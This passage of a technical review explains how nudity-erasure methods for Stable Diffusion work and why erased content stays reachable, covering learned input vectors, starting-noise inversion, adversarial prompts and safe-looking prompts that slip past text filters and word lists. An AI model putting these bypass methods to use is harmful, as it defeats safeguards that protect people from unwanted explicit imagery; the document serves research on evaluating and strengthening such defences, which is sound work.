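Only SLD's two stronger settings work better than negative prompts, though Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD works better in general. At the maximum setting, the classifiers flagged 6% of images, but most of these may be harmless, because the paper estimates that the classifiers' false-positive rate is about as high.

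Steering has an advantage over methods that train on a single word because it covers every prompt, including those that never mention nudity. But anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, as they can an image checker. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) say in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that this is why later researchers turned to changing the weights themselves.

### Fine-tuning away from a concept's name

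Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes a model to suppress a concept using only the concept's name and no pictures. *FlowErase-RL* and *Receler*, two later papers on concept erasure, both describe the procedure. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The copy in training first generates a partly denoised latent. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that latent twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The developer computes a target from these two estimates and adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for the name moves closer to that target.

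With $\theta_0$ for the frozen weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training and $c$ for the embedding of the name, the loss as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, restate it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)]\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is the concept's direction, which is the original model's estimate with the concept's name minus its estimate without it. The target is the unconditional estimate minus $\eta$ times that direction. This is the guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$, so ESD trains something like a negative prompt into the weights.

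Guidance then amplifies the effect. Suppose training succeeds exactly, with $\eta$ equal to 1 and no change to the estimate for the empty prompt. At a guidance scale of 5, the word moved the original model towards nudity by five times the concept's direction, and it moves the edited model equally far the opposite way.

Training is short; the baseline in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) takes 200 steps with $\eta$ at 1. The same objective can be adapted to newer architectures. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models that applies the loss to the estimated direction of travel and penalizes attention to the tokens of the concept's name. This penalty may miss some of the concept's meaning, since other token positions can carry it too.

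Pham and colleagues express the target as a probability. ESD aims for a model in which

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $x$ is a picture and $P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)$ is how strongly the original model associates it with the concept. If this is 0.9 for one picture and 0.1 for another, then with $\eta$ at 1 the second becomes nine times more likely relative to the first than it was before. Taken alone, the formula seems to push the concept down everywhere. But the loss only ever uses the embedding of the concept's name, and Pham and colleagues therefore hypothesise that ESD suppresses a concept only when the prompt names it. That is too strong for nudity, because ESD also reduced it on the I2P prompts, many of which don't mention it. Still, nothing in the loss requires that reduction.

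ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the others. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), ESD-x suits concepts tied to particular prompts, such as an artist's style, while ESD-u suits concepts that should disappear more generally, such as nudity. This fits the earlier example, in which a car's features came partly from self-attention even when the prompt didn't contain the word "car".

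Tests on I2P support the choice. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UCE, reports that ESD-u reduced nudity by 64% compared with the original model. UCE, which edits only cross-attention, reduced it by 49%, and ESD-x performed about as well as UCE. But ESD-u also changed ordinary pictures the most. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, its pictures differed from the original model's by 0.23, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.12 for UCE.

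Researchers disagree about whether ESD aims at the right target. *All but One* (2023) criticises it for turning the erased concept into something completely unrelated and for disturbing other concepts. One alternative is to train the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. Another is concept ablation, which maps a concept to a broader one, for example "grumpy cat" to "cat" (Kumari and colleagues, *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, 2023). *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) questions whether removing nudity requires training outside cross-attention. It suggests that negative guidance is a weak target for something so common in the model, and notes that steering methods with the same target also struggled with nudity.

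Gong and colleagues found 21 explicit detections after concept ablation and 25 after ESD-u, which slightly favours the alternative target. However, they let concept ablation change the whole U-Net, and its ordinary pictures drifted about twice as far from the original model's as ESD-u's did. The difference in detections could come from changing more weights as easily as from the target.

Both are far below the 98 explicit detections for SLD at its medium setting and the 151 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This agrees with Gandikota and colleagues' claim that ESD removes more nudity than steering or data filtering, at least for these versions and settings.

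### Solving for new key and value matrices

UCE computes the new key and value matrices directly, without training, in less than a minute. The developer lists vectors to edit, each with a replacement, and vectors to preserve. To suppress nudity, the developer uses the embedding of an empty prompt as the replacement. For an artist's name, the replacement might be the embedding of the word "art".

Gong and colleagues write the objective with explicit weights:

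$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

$W^{\text{old}}$ is an original key or value matrix and $W$ its replacement. (The formula treats each embedding vector as a column, so the matrix comes before it.) The set $E$ holds the vectors $c_i$ to edit, with replacements $c_i^*$, and $P$ holds those to preserve. The first term moves the output for "nudity" towards the old output for an empty prompt. The second keeps the outputs for preserved words where they were, and the third penalises any change to the matrix. Because every term is a squared distance, there is an exact solution:

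$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top+\lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top+\lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}$$

The main text of the UCE paper gives only the first two terms. The third corresponds to a step in its appendix, where Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also preserve one vector along each axis of the embedding space. Without this step, a short list of words can produce a matrix that has no inverse, so the solution doesn't exist. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that the term also helps preserve other concepts. Gong and colleagues set both weights to 0.1.

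The simplest case, with one edited vector $c$ and no preserved words, shows what happens to all the other inputs. The solution then reduces to

$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}\Big(x+\frac{c^\top x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda_2}\,(c^*-c)\Big)$$

for any input vector $x$. The fraction measures how far $x$ overlaps with $c$. Take vectors of length 1 and $\lambda_2$ at 0.1. For $c$ itself the fraction is 0.91, so the edited matrix treats "nudity" as 91% empty prompt and 9% nudity. A vector with no overlap passes through unchanged. A paraphrase with an overlap of 0.5 has a fraction of 0.45, so it loses most of its component along $c$ but keeps everything it carries in other directions. If some of those directions also lead the image model to draw nudity, the edit does nothing about them.

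When a concept has several tokens, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues align only the last token's vector with that of the replacement's last token, so the list is even narrower than it looks. The new matrices process every position in the prompt, including the end-of-text token, but they change the output at each position only as far as that position's vector overlaps with one on the list.

Overlap also causes problems for harmless words. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare UCE's solution to a line of best fit, which minimises the total error without necessarily passing through any of the points. They prove that when a preserved vector overlaps with the edited one, the edit must change the preserved vector's output by at least a corresponding amount. Their own method allows only edits that leave every preserved vector's output unchanged.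 They applied it to both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, so closed-form edits aren't limited to U-Nets, but their experiments covered objects and styles rather than nudity.

UCE suppressed objects better than ESD-u did, but suppressed nudity less well. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 2.6% of pictures with UCE, 12.6% with ESD-u and 78.2% with the original model. In a test of nudity erasure, Gong and colleagues counted 56 explicit detections for UCE and 25 for ESD-u. The difference between objects and nudity may arise because prompts in object-erasure tests normally name the object, and UCE edits the model's response to that name, whereas many I2P prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

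### Pushing down the concept itself

Gradient ascent starts from pictures. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the noise estimates for a picture improve. Gradient ascent takes pictures of the unwanted concept and changes the weights so that the estimates get worse:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss on those pictures, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\beta$ sets the size of each step. The loss is a squared error, which has no upper limit, so the developer has to stop the process before the model becomes bad at everything else.

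Task vectors reach a similar end by a detour. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw more of the unwanted concept, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta=\theta_0-\beta\tau$$

The task vector $\tau$ is the difference between the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and the original ones, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, subtracting $\tau$ with $\beta$ at 1 lowers the original weight to 0.44. Subtraction isn't guaranteed to produce the opposite behaviour, because a neural network isn't linear, but earlier work had found that it often does in language models and CLIP classifiers.

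Task vectors are attractive because the edit need not depend on any prompt. Pham and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. After they retrained the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0, different prompts still produced a 0 with high probability. A task vector, which they obtained by fine-tuning without any prompt, lowered that probability across the prompts they searched. Eight numbers are few enough to search on a grid, but such a search is not feasible for the embeddings of a real image model.

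The strength $\beta$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the concept survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse in general. Pham and colleagues therefore tune it against many different embeddings that produce the concept, rather than its name alone. They also edit only some of the weights to limit the damage.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on ten objects and three art styles. It proposes that ESD and UCE mainly redirect the model's guidance and leave its knowledge of the concept in place, while gradient ascent and task vectors make the concept itself less likely. The two groups gave similar results when prompts simply named the concept. A classifier still found the concept in 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent, 1.0% after ESD-u, 2.2% after a task vector, 3.6% after ESD-x and 4.4% after UCE.

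The methods differ much more in how much they damage unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these concepts in 75% of pictures after UCE, 70% to 71% after either form of ESD, 60% after a task vector and 52% after gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues also found that models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors often replaced the erased concept with one consistent alternative, while ESD models produced more varied pictures. They take this as support for their distinction, though they admit that redirected guidance sometimes yields a consistent replacement too.

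### Which inputs each method covers

| Method | What it changes | Target | Inputs with a specified target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training pictures | No explicit pictures to learn from | None directly |
| Negative prompt and SLD | Noise estimates during sampling | Away from the estimate for a fixed text | Every prompt, but relative to that text only |
| ESD | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or all other layers (ESD-u) | Unconditional estimate minus a multiple of the concept's direction | The concept's name |
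| Concept ablation | Cross-attention or the whole U-Net | The estimate for a broader concept | Prompts with the concept's name |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | The output for an empty prompt | The listed vectors |
| Gradient ascent | The weights | Worse estimates on pictures of the concept | The pictures used |
| Task vectors | The weights | The reverse of fine-tuning towards the concept | None directly; the pictures used set the direction |

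Pham and colleagues give a name, conditional safety, to what most erasure methods optimise:

$$S_{\text{conditional}}=\max_{p\in C}P\big(G(p)\in U\big)$$

$C$ is a list of prompts, $G(p)$ is the picture that the model makes from prompt $p$, and $U$ is the set of unsafe pictures. The formula gives the probability of an unsafe picture for the worst prompt on the list. If the list contains only "nudity", a model that always makes landscapes from that word gets a perfect score of 0, even if it makes unsafe pictures from other prompts.

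In practice the effect spreads beyond the list, because prompts share weights and their vectors overlap. ESD-u cut the explicit detections on I2P from 258 to 25 and UCE cut them to 56, which wouldn't have happened if the effect had stayed within the list. But the developer doesn't control how far it spreads. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring concepts related to the one it erases, and Huang and colleagues similarly point out that a model may still draw jeeps after UCE has erased "car".

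Erasing a longer list of words can make a model worse at ordinary pictures, and no list can cover every embedding that points partly towards nudity. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested long lists of artists' names. UCE could erase 100 names with little harm to ordinary pictures, but when it erased 500, the score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. A long list of paraphrases of "nudity" might do less damage, because the paraphrases probably overlap more than artists' names do.

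## Why suppressed nudity can remain reachable

UCE computes new outputs for a short list of vectors, and ESD trains a model on a single name. Neither method includes a step to find and delete what the network has learned about naked bodies. The central hypothesis about the remaining nudity is that many edits redirect particular inputs but leave the visual knowledge in place, so an input that the edit did not redirect can still produce a nude picture. Early support for this idea came from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), in which, according to Lu and colleagues, Pham and colleagues brought erased concepts back by changing only the model's input.

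A model could still store everything it needs to draw a nude figure even if no prompt that anyone would type produced one. Most experiments on the subject test whether the knowledge is stored, not whether a user can reach it, and they require full access to the weights.

### A UCE edit small enough to check by hand

Real prompt vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show what a UCE edit does. Suppose the original key or value matrix is the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The concept to erase is $(1,0,0)$. A neutral word, $(0,1,0)$, serves as the replacement and is also the one vector to preserve. With the penalty on changes to the matrix, $\lambda_2$, at 0.1, UCE's formula gives

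$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0&0\\0.91&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The concept's output is now about $(0.09,\,0.91,\,0)$, nearly the same as the neutral word's, and the neutral word's output is unchanged, so a developer who tested only these two words would be satisfied with the result.

But a synonym the developer did not list, $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$, comes out as about $(0.05,\,0.55,\,0.8)$. Like any paraphrase under UCE, it loses most of the part it shares with the concept and keeps the rest, which here is the third number.

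The edited matrix can still produce the concept's old output, $(1,0,0)$. A matrix with a determinant of zero flattens at least one direction, so no input can produce certain outputs. This matrix has a determinant of about 0.09, so every output has some input that produces it. In this example, the input that produces $(1,0,0)$ is about 15 times as long as the concept's own vector, so ordinary words might never come near it. The determinant shrinks towards zero along with $\lambda_2$, so the penalty that protects other words also keeps the erased output obtainable.

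The argument also applies to the full-size edit. In the solution as Gong and colleagues write it, each new matrix is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the listed embedding vectors and the two weights. If the lists and weights are the same throughout, the factor is identical in every cross-attention layer. UCE is therefore equivalent to leaving the image model unchanged and multiplying every prompt vector by one fixed matrix before the model receives it. Unless that matrix has a determinant of zero, there is a set of vectors for which the edited layers compute exactly the keys and values that the original layers computed for "nudity".

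This shows only that such vectors exist. The text encoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible vectors, so there may be no prompt that produces these. The toy example also leaves out the text encoder, the many positions in a prompt, the softmax and all the later layers, which determine whether a given vector leads to a nude picture. It also doesn't apply to ESD-u, which changes layers that never receive the prompt directly.

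Gong and colleagues used a full-size counterpart of this vector to get nude figures from a UCE-edited model. They computed it from the key and value matrices before and after the edit, without using any pictures. A second version kept closer to zero also worked, so the input may not have to be as extreme as in the toy. They show example pictures for both versions but give no success rate.

The developer can redirect such a vector too once someone has found it, but there may be others. *SuMa* (2025) learned vectors for a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4 over several rounds, and those from the first four rounds all carried significant information about it, whether the concept was a person, an object or an artist's style. But after the researchers eliminated the whole space spanned by the first three vectors, later ones no longer brought the concept back. This is more encouraging than the existence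 argument, because it suggests that a narrow concept may have only a few useful directions. Nudity may well have more, since it appears in far more varied pictures than a golf ball does.

### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the model's guidance, which they think ESD and UCE do. Destruction-based removal makes the concept itself less likely, which they think gradient ascent and task vectors do.

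The guidance formula helps to separate the two. With prompt $c$ and guidance scale $\alpha$, the sampler roughly favours pictures in proportion to

$$P(x)\,P(c\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the model is to produce picture $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how strongly it associates that picture with the prompt. Avoidance lowers the second factor when $c$ is the concept's name. Another prompt has its own second factor, so it can still lead to the same picture. Removal lowers $P(x)$, which is common to all prompts.

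One test with the concept's name isn't enough to distinguish removal, where the model has lost the concept, from avoidance, where the name no longer leads to it. Both produce a picture of something else, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters, as Lu and colleagues point out.

The researchers applied several probes to their edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had erased objects, such as a church or a garbage truck, and art styles, but not nudity. The main measure, which applies only to the objects, is how often a classifier recognised the erased object in the pictures.

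One probe, called textual inversion, keeps the edited model fixed and learns a new input vector for the concept from 100 pictures of it. In another, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. A third adds extra noise after every step, so that generation can depart from its usual path, and keeps the best of 24 attempts.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned vector | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise, best of 24 |
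|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The methods differ most when tested with the learned vector. The rate at which the classifier recognises the erased concept rises to 71.2% for UCE, close to the 75.0% for unrelated concepts from the UCE models, but stays at 0.6% for gradient ascent. It rises from 4.0% to 58.2% for RECE, Gong and colleagues' own method, which repeats the UCE edit on newly found vectors, so redirecting a few more inputs did not remove the concept here.

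Lu and colleagues also ran an established attack that optimises the text of the prompt. It recovered the concept less often, in 26.8% of cases for UCE and 16.6% for ESD-u, but it still succeeded in 6.5% of cases for gradient ascent. The two searches differed in more than the kind of input, so the comparison is only rough. The result fits the distinction between storage and access, because some vectors that recover the concept may have no text that produces them.

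### Probes that leave the prompt alone

The other probes keep the concept's name as the prompt, so their results can't come from finding a better prompt. They instead give the edited model help with the picture, and that help may already contain some of the concept.

In the finishing probe, the original model runs the first ten of 50 steps and an edited model runs the last 40. Overall shapes form early, so the unfinished picture may already contain the outline of a church. The classifier recognised 62.1% of pictures finished by a UCE model, compared with 78.0% when the original model did all 50 steps. But models edited with gradient ascent received the same unfinished pictures and completed a recognisable object in only 3.2% of cases, so the early steps are not enough on their own. General damage can't explain a rate that low, since the classifier still recognised 52.2% of those models' pictures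 of unrelated concepts.

The finishing probe also exposed a weakness in STEREO, a defence that combines a search for adversarial prompts with further training. The learned vector had succeeded against STEREO 6.3% of the time. In the finishing probe, the erased object appeared in 3.2% of pictures when the edited model took over after five steps, and in 21.2% when it took over after ten.

The figures for added noise are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 pictures. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one of the 24 would show it 21% of the time. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them had the same number of attempts, and gradient ascent again scores well below UCE and both forms of ESD.

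A comparison of samplers suggests that the special probe may not be the main reason erased concepts reappear. The concepts appeared close to 0% of the time with the standard sampler, which adds no noise during generation. With two other samplers, which add ordinary amounts of noise, they appeared 13% to 14% of the time for ESD-u and 17% to 18% for UCE. A developer who tests an edit with only one sampler may therefore overestimate how well it works.

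Inpainting gave the least useful numbers. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. A classifier then recognised the object in 62% to 69% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 78% for the original model. However, the classifier was given the whole picture, and the square covered only about a fifth of it, so it can often recognise an object such as a garbage truck from the part the model didn't change.

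They therefore also used CLIP to score how well the filled square alone matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent on this measure but worse in every other probe. A model edited with a task vector had resisted the learned vector, but it still filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

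The division into avoidance and removal is a useful approximation, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't absolute. In selected cases, added noise brought a concept back after gradient ascent even though both searches over inputs had failed. The version of the study published at the NeurIPS conference adds a probe in which a small classifier steers each denoising step towards the erased concept. Lu and colleagues report that this probe revealed traces in models that had withstood other probes. They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, though their evidence covers only the methods they tested, on one old model.

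Applying it to nudity takes some inference. A church has parts that few other things share, but a nude figure shares its face, hands, posture and much of its skin with permitted pictures of people. An edit that removed all the knowledge needed to draw nudity would probably damage those pictures too. Developers try to prevent this damage, so their edits are more likely to work by avoidance. UCE also did worse on nudity than on objects in the earlier comparisons with ordinary prompts, so there is no reason to think it removes nudity more thoroughly than objects.

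### Nudity and the starting noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested nudity using the model's other input, the starting noise. They reasoned that if a concept has been properly erased, no plausible starting noise should lead the model to produce a good picture of it. For each nude picture in a set, they ran the denoising process backwards through the edited model to estimate a starting noise, then ran the model forwards from that noise and compared the result with the original picture.

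Rusanovsky and colleagues did this for eight models edited to suppress nudity, including ones made with UCE and ESD, and for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A detector found nudity in 100% of the reconstructed pictures from every model. The reconstructions were also very accurate. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, was between 34.05 and 34.32 decibels for the edited models and 34.21 for the original. This corresponds to a typical error of about 5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

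Accuracy would mean little if the noise had to be bizarre, so they also compared it with the random noise from which generation normally starts. Their measure is

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,\mathcal{N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,\mathcal{N})}$$

Here $E$ is the distribution of likelihoods for the starting noises recovered from nude pictures, $R$ is the same for a reference set of everyday photographs, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the same for random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. If erasure had made the noises behind nude pictures very unlikely without affecting those behind everyday photographs, $d$ would be large. A value near 1 means that the noises behind nude pictures are about as typical as those behind everyday photographs.

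The value of $d$ was 1.37 for both the original model and UCE, 1.45 for ESD, and 1.39 for AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts. By this measure, the edits barely changed how plausible the starting noise for a nude picture was.

Two methods, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, made nudity less typical but disturbed ordinary pictures even more. The distance from random noise grew to between five and seven times the original model's for nude pictures, and to more than twelve times for ordinary photographs. The ratios for the two methods, 0.54 and 0.80, hide both increases, so they can seem to show that erasure made nudity more plausible than ordinary pictures.

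Rusanovsky and colleagues also tested whether each picture depends on a single starting noise. For each of five nude pictures, they found ten starting noises, beginning each search from a different unrelated photograph. The noises differed widely, with average cosine distances between 0.72 and 0.79, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. Part of this variation comes from the decoder that turns latents into pixels, since the search begins there and erasure never edits it. The detector still found nudity in 98% to 100% of the reconstructions, so even if a developer could block one starting noise for a picture, others would remain.

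The researchers did not measure how often random seeds lead to nudity, and their results don't mean that a user with a random seed is likely to get it. A starting noise can look typical and still be one of an astronomical number of equally typical ones. The researchers also needed the model's weights and a finished nude picture to start, and someone who already has the picture gains little from having a model redraw it.

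### Whether a probe can create what it finds

When a probe produces a nude picture, the content may have come from the model or from the probe itself. Learned vectors raise this concern because textual inversion was designed to add concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes it as a way to inject a concept from a few reference pictures into a model whose weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues gave it 100 pictures of the concept they were looking for, so some of the 71.2% for UCE might come from those pictures.

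Starting noise can carry even more information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of a finished picture, so it has room for everything in that picture. In a test on objects in *M-ErasureBench*, researchers with full access to the weights worked backwards from pictures to starting noise. Nearly all the erased object classes then reappeared more than half the time, even when the prompt was empty or just the word "image". Such a prompt doesn't specify an object, so the choice of object must have come from the noise.

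The best control would be a second model, trained in the same way on data without the concept. If a probe recovered the concept much more often from the edited model than from the control, the difference would measure how much of the concept the edit left behind. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Rusanovsky and colleagues made this comparison.

Lu and colleagues' results for gradient ascent are a partial substitute. The vector was learned from pictures, as it was for the other models, yet the object appeared in only 0.6% of cases. Learning a free vector from 100 pictures is evidently not enough to make every version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce a church. If the search alone explained why the object appeared, UCE and ESD-u should also have had similar rates, but theirs were 71.2% and 31.8%.

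This control has a flaw. Gradient ascent trains a model to make bad estimates on pictures of churches, so the model may be harder to teach the concept than one that had never seen a church. The 0.6% could therefore understate how much a probe can teach a model that lacks the concept. The result supports the view that the UCE and ESD models retained much of the concept, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from what they had retained.

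Rusanovsky and colleagues offer two comparisons for the starting-noise test. The first is with the original model, which reconstructed images almost as accurately as the edited models did. They take this as a sign that erasure left the concept in place, but the same result would appear if the method could reconstruct nearly any natural picture, whatever the model had learned.

Their second comparison tests that possibility with a picture that no model would have learned. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them and ran the result through the same procedure. The reconstruction scored 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact church. The typical error was about 45 on the pixel scale for the shuffled picture and about 12 for the intact one. The starting noise for the shuffled picture was also less typical. So the method does not reconstruct all images equally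 well.

That is reassuring, but it is only one picture, and a shuffled church is much stranger than a nude person. A model that had never seen a nude might still reconstruct one quite accurately from what it had learned about related pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid the issue by counting a picture as remembered if the model can generate it, whether it draws on training examples or on generalisation. That definition is reasonable for someone worried about what a released model can produce, but the 100% detection rate is weak evidence that erasure left specific knowledge of nudity behind.

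If an erased concept returns after a little training on something else, the weights probably still held most of it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used a method called MACE to erase cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and after fine-tuning, cars reappeared in response to the prompt "A photo of an airplane". In a separate test with ten erased celebrities, the paper reports 16% resurgence after fine-tuning on 50 samples, and 12% after 20 training steps on a larger set. This evidence is weaker if any of the fine-tuning pictures resembled the erased concept, because they could have taught it again. The tests also did not involve nudity.

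The objection largely fails for UCE. Gong and colleagues computed their vector without using nude pictures, so it can't have brought in content from them. They did use the original model's key and value matrices, but these only convert prompt vectors into inputs for attention. UCE doesn't change the layers that turn those inputs into a body. ESD-u changes most of those layers, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

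Gong and colleagues still counted explicit detections on the I2P prompts after UCE and after ESD-u. These were ordinary prompts that nobody had tuned against the edited models, and a line of text doesn't contain enough information to teach a model what a naked body looks like. Unless all the detections were mistakes, both models could still draw nudity, and a person typing a prompt could reach it. The counts don't show how much an edit removed. The large fall in detections after ESD-u could come from partial removal, or from avoidance that happens to cover most of the prompts on the list.

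## Why filters and the image model read a prompt differently

Models edited to suppress nudity still draw it from some ordinary prompts. A company that hosts such a model can use a filter to check prompts before they reach the model and an image checker to check the images it generates. The prompt filter has to predict from the text what the model will draw. It often gets this wrong because it is a separate program, built from different data and for a different purpose than the image model.

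Let $F(p)$ be the filter's risk score for prompt $p$, and $\tau$ the threshold at which it blocks a request. If $G(p,s)$ is the picture that the image model makes from that prompt with seed $s$, and $U$ is the set of nude pictures, a failure needs only

$$F(p)<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad G(p,s)\in U$$

Developers typically fit the filter $F$ to labelled texts, while the image model $G$ is trained on captioned pictures, so nothing ensures that the two agree on a given prompt. $F$ also doesn't take the seed as input. If a prompt produces a nude figure with one seed in ten, even an ideal filter can only output a risk of 10%.

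The same text can also be riskier in one model than in another. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran sexual prompts from the I2P benchmark through five recent open models. An automated judge found pornographic content in 3% to 16% of the pictures, depending on the model. A filter that reads only the text would give each prompt the same score regardless of the model.

### Misses and false alarms

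A filter either blocks a prompt or passes it, and the prompt either would or would not have produced a nude picture, so there are four possible outcomes. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 10,000 prompts, 200 of which would produce nudity. The filter scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Nude, blocked | Nude, passed (miss) | Harmless, blocked (false alarm) | Harmless, passed |
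|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 9,702 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 9,310 |
| 0.3 | 184 | 16 | 1,470 | 8,330 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 40 more nude pictures and blocks 392 more harmless requests, about ten for each picture stopped. Lowering it further to 0.3 blocks about 41 more harmless requests for each additional picture stopped. Sixteen prompts still get through, because their wording looks more innocent than that of many harmless prompts. A threshold low enough to catch them would make the service nearly useless.

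*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in practice. The study gave five image-generation systems both harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely look risky, in nine categories including sexual content, violence and privacy. The systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The paper attributes the mistaken refusals partly to sensitive keywords that trigger a refusal whatever the context.

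The harmless prompts were selected because another model tended to refuse them, so the refusal rates don't apply to everyday requests. The correlation is also across different systems and categories, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing one filter's threshold.

### What each filter has to go on

A word list checks only whether the prompt contains certain strings of letters. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) checked the prompts in I2P against a list of about 800 words banned on Midjourney, a commercial image service. The list would have blocked 34% of them. About 1,100 of the others were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate picture in Stable Diffusion, though "inappropriate" here includes violence and other disturbing content. The list missed misspellings and closely related forms of some of its words.

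In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured how much a word list depends on exact wording. They built a set of prompts around 723 harmful concepts, many unrelated to nudity, and tested filters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. When the harmful prompts contained the listed words, the word list classified 80.5% of all prompts correctly. When synonyms replaced those words, accuracy fell to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, so the share of harmful prompts that the list caught must have fallen by about 51 percentage points.

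Text classifiers handle synonyms better because they are language models that process the whole sentence. In the same study, a language model with seven billion parameters scored 74.7% with the original words and 76.4% with synonyms. But a text classifier checks only the text, and a harmless sentence can produce an unsafe picture.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) gives the clearest evidence of this. In a public challenge, participants looked for prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures. About half of these pictures were sexually explicit. Five professional raters then judged each of roughly 1,500 submissions. A set of text classifiers flagged only 31% of the prompts the raters considered unsafe.

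The raters and the classifiers agreed that 657 of the prompts were safe, yet the raters judged 64% of the pictures from those prompts unsafe. A text filter that matched human judgement perfectly would have passed all 657 prompts. Participants submitted prompts because they had seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures, so the 64% does not estimate the rate for prompts in general. The classifiers flagged another 132 prompts that the raters considered safe, and 37% of the pictures from these were unsafe, so some flags that looked like false alarms were on prompts that did produce unsafe pictures.

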